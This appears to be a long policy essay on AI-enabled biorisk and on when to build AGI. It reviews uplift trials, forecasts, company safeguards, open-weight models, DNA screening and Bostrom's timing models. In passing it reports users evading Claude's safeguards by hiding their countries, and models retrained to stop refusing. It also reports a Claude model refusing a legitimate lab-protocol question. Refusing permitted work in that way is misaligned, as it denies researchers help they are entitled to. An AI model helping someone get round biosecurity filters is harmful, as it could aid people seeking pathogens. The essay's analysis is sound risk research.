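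Past attacks give some support to both sides of Fearon's argument. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to carry out biological attacks in the early 1990s and failed. In 2001, letters containing a biological agent killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a single experienced government scientist had sent them. Expertise seems to have mattered more than money, and AI might supply expertise. But neither case involved a disease that spreads from person to person, and Fearon cites a 2025 review that found experts still divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

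He hopes that the United States and China will cooperate against this danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons. Compliance would be harder to verify than it was then, because legitimate biology looks much like weapons work and wide access to biology brings enormous benefits.

### Tests of what AI knows

Researchers worry about chatbots that help people find information and plan, and about specialised AI tools that design biological material. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early research on both and argued that nobody can say whether AI raises the risk without a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. Its co-authors include Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change the world slowly.

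Scientists have since used AI design tools to produce novel viruses. The first, announced in 2025, infect only bacteria. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cites recent work of this kind and argues that governments should build defences before anyone demonstrates a weapon. However, most published tests of how much AI helps people have used chatbots rather than design tools.

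The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Götting and colleagues, who wrote the test, reported that o3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while the experts averaged 22%. Although o3 did better than nearly all the experts, it was still wrong more than half the time, which is a serious problem for a novice who can't tell which answers to trust.

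AI also greatly helps novices with biology they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks that took up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so they were not making full use of it.

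### A trial in a real laboratory

Uplift is the ability a person gains from AI beyond what other tools would give. The largest test of uplift in a physical laboratory is a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps of building a virus. The virus was a harmless one used in research. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

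| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Forecasters' median prediction for all three tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Researchers' own planning assumption for all three tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, five without AI and four with it. That is too few to show that AI is useless. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The participants with AI got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Still, it makes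 a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks. It was harder in other ways, because the participants had 156 hours, about four working weeks, and could not study at home. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

### Why good answers did not become good results

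One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that this protects us less than many people assume. It distinguishes basic manual skills, which take weeks to learn, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so basic skills are common. But "myth" is too strong a word, given how few of Active Site's novices had finished after eight weeks.

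Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. In one stage, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials. Since only 12 completed the stage, practical skill had looked like the main obstacle.

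Of those 29, 41% succeeded. If the same share of all 60 had succeeded after better advice, about 25 people would have completed the stage. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised the right materials may also have been better at the practical work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

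Laboratory robots might also replace some manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote instructions for a robot to carry out a routine, harmless laboratory procedure. The model corrected its instructions when researchers showed it error messages, and the robot then completed the procedure in all three attempts. Someone still had to provide the robot and materials, so this kind of automation removes only part of the difficulty.

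AI's help to trained biologists may be a more urgent concern than its help to novices. Raising a trained person's chance of success from 10% to 20% adds ten percentage points, while raising a novice's from 0.1% to 0.5% adds less than half a point. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, 33 biologists with doctorates worked on plans for a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though none of the plans was fully workable. The test covered only plans, and comparable laboratory trials with experts are missing. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends starting now to pilot ways of running such trials.

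### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to turn this evidence into yearly probabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing at least 100,000, by accident or on purpose. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before Active Site's results came out, and 65 of them again afterwards. Their survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

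| Survey | What forecasters assumed | Median chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| First, experts only | nothing about AI's progress | 0.3% |
| First, experts only | AI reaches several biological capabilities | 1.5% |
| Second | nothing, before seeing the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Second | nothing, after seeing them | 0.2% |
| Second | a new trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
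| Second | a new trial in which 50% succeed | 1.3% |

A chance of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. The 1.5% figure assumes AI capabilities that include matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts thought this was years away, but o3 had done it by the time the study came out. Active Site's novices used models of about that standard and gained little in the laboratory, so o3's result does not show that the risk is now 1.5%.

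The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the second survey, a quarter of them put the initial risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Virologists overestimated the novices the most, predicting that 40% of those with AI would succeed.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than a global catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. Specialists' answers imply a yearly chance of 0.18% before 2030 and 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, while superforecasters' answers imply 0.04% and 0.06%. If the specialists' 0.18% and the later experts' 0.3% were both right, more than half of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people would kill at least 80 million,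 which is hard to believe. Different people answered the two surveys, and only 14 specialists answered the older one. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that AI could multiply the risk than of the size of the risk.

### What AI companies did

The leading companies added safeguards before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. It described this as a precaution, taken because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In a small planning exercise, people using the model had scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. The protections include AI filters that check questions and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

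OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it classed its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability and turned on extra filters and monitoring. It too had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. This caution seems right even though the later trial found little uplift, because a trial takes months to run while models keep improving. GovAI recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

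Filters that block malicious biology questions also block many harmless ones. If one biology question in a million is malicious, a filter that stops 95% of the malicious questions and 1% of the harmless ones will block more than 10,000 harmless questions for every malicious one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. In the example, cutting the harmless blocks by 85% would still leave about 1,600 for every malicious question blocked.

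In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Vetting applicants lets legitimate researchers do more, but it would not reliably stop someone like the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

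Safeguards can also fail. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from AI. Kaelber (2026) describes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the users, but Gounder (2026) warns in *Anthropic report* that no law required it to. The users were scientists, which is another reason to study uplift for experts.

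### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer can't see what people ask, block their accounts or withdraw the model. People can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Filters on the leading commercial models therefore protect only against people who have no good open-weight alternative.

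bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) shows how small the gap can be. The blog's author and a colleague asked several models a legitimate question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The colleague, an expert in the subject, gave the best answers from two Chinese open-weight models 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. One of the two cost five cents. This was a single question with one judge, so it says little about the models' general ability, but the refusal clearly inconvenienced a legitimate researcher without keeping the information from anyone else.

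Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed selected biology texts from a small model's training data. This barely reduced the model's general abilities, and the model still lacked the knowledge after considerable retraining. But it could still use such information if someone supplied it, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing information.

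If open-weight models are six months behind the best commercial models, safeguards on the commercial models delay wide access to a dangerous ability by about six months. The delay helps mainly if governments and companies use it to improve other defences.

### What AI can do for defence

#### Vaccines and tests

AI can help to design vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, but design took up little of the time needed to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after scientists published the sequence. Eliminating two days of design would have saved less than 1% of that time.

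AI could save more time by helping researchers prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, plan smaller trials and run factories better. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days, but even that might be too slow. If infections double every five days, they grow about a million-fold in 100 days, unless the disease starts to run out of people to infect first. If precautions slow the doubling to every ten days, infections grow only about a thousand-fold.

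Diagnostic tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. German scientists published a Covid-19 test within days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, but faulty kits held up testing in the United States for weeks.

#### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order, and most of the large ones check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is an attractive way to stop an attack because it works no matter which AI model the attacker used. Gounder says American rules still leave gaps in the screening.

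AI can both weaken screening and repair it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the improved tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey thought compulsory screening and strong safeguards on AI models would together cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to about 0.4%.

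#### Surveillance

Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers and look for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. This could reveal a new pathogen before doctors know to test for it. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), writes that AI is changing how health agencies build such monitoring systems. AI is well suited to finding faint trends in huge amounts of data. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner is one sixteenth of the size, though this helps only if officials act on the warning.

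#### Cleaner indoor air

Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light can slow the spread of an airborne disease that nobody has yet identified. Suppose each infected person infects two others every five days. Starting from a single case, the 20th round of spread, at day 100, would produce about a million new infections. If cleaner air prevented 40% of transmission, each person would infect 1.2 others, and that round would produce about 38.

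Real buildings would not achieve such a uniform reduction, and people would still infect one another at close range. But the example shows why even a moderately effective defence can be very valuable. This defence also doesn't depend much on AI, since the main difficulty is paying for equipment and installing it in millions of buildings.

### Whether defence can keep up

ScholarPeer describes a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in 512 would get past all nine. But an attacker with a job in a suitable laboratory might have to get past only three, which would give them a one in eight chance of getting through. The layers also improve at different speeds. A company can update its screening software in days, but new ventilation takes years.

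Attackers face delays too, because they have to obtain materials and make experiments work. Defenders have far more money and people, and companies can give them the best models months before anything similar is freely available. If governments use that lead to prepare before an attack, they could stay ahead. Slow preparation is more dangerous with biological attacks than with clean energy, because an outbreak could grow a thousandfold while officials decide what to buy.

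The balance between attack and defence is different for biological and nuclear weapons. A disarming nuclear strike has to destroy almost all of the enemy's weapons, while preventing a biological attack requires stopping almost every attempt. If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter an attacker who can't be identified or who expects to die. Once an outbreak has begun, however, defenders don't have to prevent every infection. They only have to keep each case from causing more than one other on average, whereas a single nuclear warhead that gets past a missile shield can destroy a city.

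The spread of AGI affects nuclear and biological risks in opposite ways. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is most at risk if one country gets far ahead of its rivals in AI, while the biological danger grows as more people get access to powerful AI. Publishing the weights of a very capable model could therefore help a weaker nuclear state protect its forces, but also make it easier for a small group to start a pandemic.

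## Whether near AGI should shift effort away from nuclear and climate risk

Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and time, and AGI could change how much good their work on nuclear and climate risk does. Some people would leave those risks to superintelligence. In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, included "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI, according to *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*. If he is right, a treaty or power line that takes ten years to complete might be ready just as people stop needing it. Whether to defer such work depends on how dangerous AGI itself would be and on what could go wrong before it arrives.

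### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk recurs for as long as some condition lasts. Nuclear war is one, because it could happen in any year that rival countries keep large arsenals. A step risk comes once, during a transition. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He thinks creating superintelligence could be a step risk if takeoff is fast.

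Bostrom also considered which dangerous technology should come first. Superintelligence could reduce the danger from advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction and nanotechnology a 5% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance is 85.5%. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from this kind of reasoning that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

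By 2014 he was more cautious, because the argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra time let researchers cut its risk from 10% to 4%, the chance of surviving both technologies would be 91.2%, and the later arrival would be better. He expected the danger to fall considerably over several decades as people learned to control AI. He also thought a decade's delay would add very little state risk.

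### What a delay costs

A simple formula describes the trade:

chance of survival = (1 − a) × (1 − r)^T

Here a is the one-time risk of existential catastrophe from AGI, r is the yearly risk from everything else until then, and T is the number of years people wait.

The table shows how low a, the risk that AGI wipes out humanity, has to fall for a ten-year delay to improve humanity's chance of survival. If a is 10% and people build AGI at once, that chance is 90%. If r, the yearly extinction risk during the wait, is 0.1%, humanity has a 99% chance of getting through the ten years, so the delay helps if it cuts a below about 9.1%. If r is 1%, the chance of getting through the wait is only about 90%, and the delay has to cut a below about 0.5%.

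| AGI risk if built now | r = 0.01% | r = 0.1% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | impossible |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 29.9% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

Published estimates of r are near the low end. Ord's figures imply about 0.08% a year for everything except AI, and those of the 2022 tournament's superforecasters imply less than 0.01%. The yearly chance of a nuclear war of any size, which someone might put at 1%, is too broad for this formula because most nuclear wars would leave billions of survivors. On Ord's figures, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AGI from 10% to below 9.3%. That reduction looks easy to achieve, provided people use the time for safety research.

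In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) calculates when people should stop waiting and launch AGI. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than r. In Binder's example, r is 0.1% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. People should then launch once that risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes roughly 22 years if it starts at 10%.

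A frightened government that cared mainly about its own survival would reach a very different answer. If it thought it had a 1% chance of destruction each year, it would launch AGI when a was about 9%. Binder points out that spreading safety techniques could then backfire. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% might persuade that government to launch when humanity would do better to wait. By the same reasoning, people who worry about AI should favor arms control, because a government that feels safer can wait longer for a safe AGI, even if its treaties never mention AI.

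### Whether AGI would end the other risks

The formula stops counting when AGI arrives, as though a successful AGI removed every other danger. Suppose it only halved them, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. Waiting would then cost half as much, and a ten-year delay would pay if it cut a below 9.5% instead of 9.1%. The case for building AGI at all would also depend much more on how far ahead people look:

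| Chance of survival, with a at 10% | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 90% | 37% |
| AGI now, halving the other risks | 86% | 55% |
| AGI now, ending the other risks | 90% | 90% |

AGI could also create a lasting danger if many states and companies ran powerful AI systems that might fail or be misused. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk, which comes from a transition, and that most existential risk is of this kind because people, not nature, cause most of it. But dangers that people create can also last, as the danger from the atomic bomb has for more than 80 years.

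### How the risks affect each other

The formula also treats a and r as independent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks the world could become more dangerous when AI is close to AGI. Such systems might help more people make bioweapons, control swarms of drones, or raise the stakes of rivalries enough to start a major war. If r rose to 0.5% at that point, a ten-year pause would have to reduce a to below about 5.4%.

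An earlier pause would be less dangerous but might achieve less. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once people can study a finished system, and then to slow as they run out of easy problems. For many of the cases he models, he therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully.

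Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move into secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. A badly run pause could therefore lengthen the wait without making AGI any safer. He considers it less risky for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that any such lead is now only a few months.

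### Counting lives instead of survival

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive now. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence able to cure ageing would raise this to 1,400. Building one immediately would then increase life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom also considers waiting while the risk falls. In his basic timing model, 2.5% of the people alive today die during each year of waiting, compared with the 0.1% annual risk in Binder's example. If the risk from launching AGI, *a*, starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best in Bostrom's model, while waiting about 22 years is best in Binder's. The gap is so large because deaths from old age, unlike extinction, leave descendants alive. Nuclear war and climate change hardly affect the timing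 in Bostrom's model, since even an extra 0.1% a year is small compared with the 2.5% from ordinary deaths.

The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die later than an even spread implies. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the best delay in the same model is four or five years.

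In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and most of what people care about besides their own wellbeing. He thinks nobody should take the gamble of building superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In a note to the paper's online version, Bostrom says he put off the analysis of existential risk and might never do it. In the discussion below another copy of the paper, the reply to a similar objection was that concern for existing people may be one component of a more plausible view.

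That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the calculation a poor guide to policy. Anyone who gives even moderate weight to future generations should want to wait longer than the optimal delay in Bostrom's model. Bostrom notes that the old, the ill and the poor also have more reason than others to want an early launch.

### How much effort to move

Most published estimates put the existential risk from AI above the risk from nuclear war or climate change, which is a good reason to spend more on AI safety regardless of when AGI arrives. The date matters because AGI might make some work on nuclear and climate risk unnecessary.

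Suppose AGI has an even chance of permanently ending a danger in ten years, and otherwise never ends it. A project that protects people only during those ten years keeps all its value. A treaty that would work from year 5 to year 55 keeps 55% of its value, and a project that would start helping after ten years keeps half. The possibility of early AGI is therefore a good reason to prefer quick projects to slow ones. It cuts a project's value by more than half only if AGI will probably end the danger before most of the project's benefits arrive.

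#### Climate change

Climate change may seem the easiest danger to postpone, because its worst effects come slowly. A Metaculus forecast gave a median date of 2033 for a demanding definition of AGI that includes skilled robotics, with a 25% chance of arrival after 2045. Even aggressive estimates have the Atlantic currents that keep Europe warm starting to collapse between 2037 and 2055, and the resulting cooling would take decades. The Amazon rainforest might take a century to turn into grassland, and the West Antarctic ice sheet would melt even more slowly.

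People would feel the damage on those dates, but the emissions that cause it come earlier. At the present rate of emissions, waiting until 2045 for AGI before making cuts would add nearly 0.4°C of warming. Climate change is also already doing harm, and an AGI built in 2033 could not help people who die in heatwaves before then.

People who expect AGI soon could reasonably shift some climate work towards measures that help quickly, such as opening cooling centres and reducing air pollution. Abandoning emissions cuts would be much riskier, because AGI may come later or prove less useful than they hope.

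#### Nuclear war

The case for leaving nuclear risk for AGI to solve is weaker, because a nuclear war could start before AGI exists. The race to build AGI may also make the next few years unusually dangerous.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* argues that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will become easier to see as AI improves. But the older dangers would continue under such an agreement. With r at 0.1%, a 50-year ban would expose humanity to about a 5% risk from other causes. If people then built AGI with a at 10%, halving r during the ban would have done as much good as cutting a to 7.7%. People who want a long ban therefore have more reason than most to care about arms control and pandemics.

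Work to reduce nuclear risk is also already short of money. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction, according to Ord. When it withdrew, some experts had to find other careers. Moving the remaining specialists to AI would probably add little to AI safety and could leave few people able to help design a successor to New START.

### How the older dangers could affect AI

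A war, a pandemic or severe climate damage could also change who builds AGI and how carefully they do it. The first nuclear test, in 1945, is an example of the risks people may accept in wartime. Baum recounts that some of the physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, and the test went ahead, though their report on the question called further work "highly desirable".

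Baum argues that desperate circumstances can sometimes justify desperate risks. A government losing a war might use the same reasoning to deploy an AGI it had barely tested. War could also bring AI development under military control. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could do the same, and that military control could lead to less openness, a greater danger of AI-assisted coups, and perhaps less competent safety work.

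A large war might instead delay AGI by destroying chip factories and power supplies. Such a delay would be much less useful than a planned pause, because safety researchers would also lose time, equipment and colleagues. Copies of the best algorithms would probably survive, so AI could advance quickly once chip production recovered. The survivors might then build AGI with no better idea of how to control it, and with weaker governments to supervise them.

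Climate damage would probably affect AI less directly. If harvests failed across Europe during a race to AGI, ministers and diplomats would have less time to negotiate limits on AGI. Some governments might also accept more risk from it in the hope that it would rescue them.

Counting on a smaller disaster to make people more careful would be unwise. Bostrom's 2014 book describes, without endorsing, the idea that a moderate catastrophe could work like an inoculation by frightening people into preparing for worse ones. Covid-19 is discouraging evidence. Ord says people united against it for only a few months before dividing along national and political lines, and that Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on defences against the next pandemic.

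### Work that helps whenever AGI arrives

Some projects are worth doing regardless of when or whether AGI arrives. Protecting nuclear warning and command systems from faults and intruders makes an accidental launch less likely today, and it would be more valuable if AI made cyberattacks more dangerous. It would also make leaders less afraid of losing contact with their forces, which would give them less reason to hand launch decisions to a machine.

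Reliable communication between rivals is cheap and quick to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct link in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A similar link could let a government explain that an autonomous drone had attacked without orders. But it would help only if the other side answered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments therefore need to agree in advance on who will answer and what they can say.

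Pandemic preparedness also helps whether AGI is near or far off. Ord favours cleaner indoor air and genetic monitoring for new pathogens, partly because neither requires people to change their behaviour much and attackers would gain little from research on them. Both would also help against ordinary diseases such as flu, so spending on them would not be wasted even if there were never another pandemic.

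Solar geoengineering is much less robust. A government might use it to hold down temperatures until AGI could remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply. If AGI came late, the world would have to keep spraying aerosols for decades. A war or pandemic that stopped the spraying would cause sudden warming on top of the original disaster, which Baum calls a "double catastrophe".
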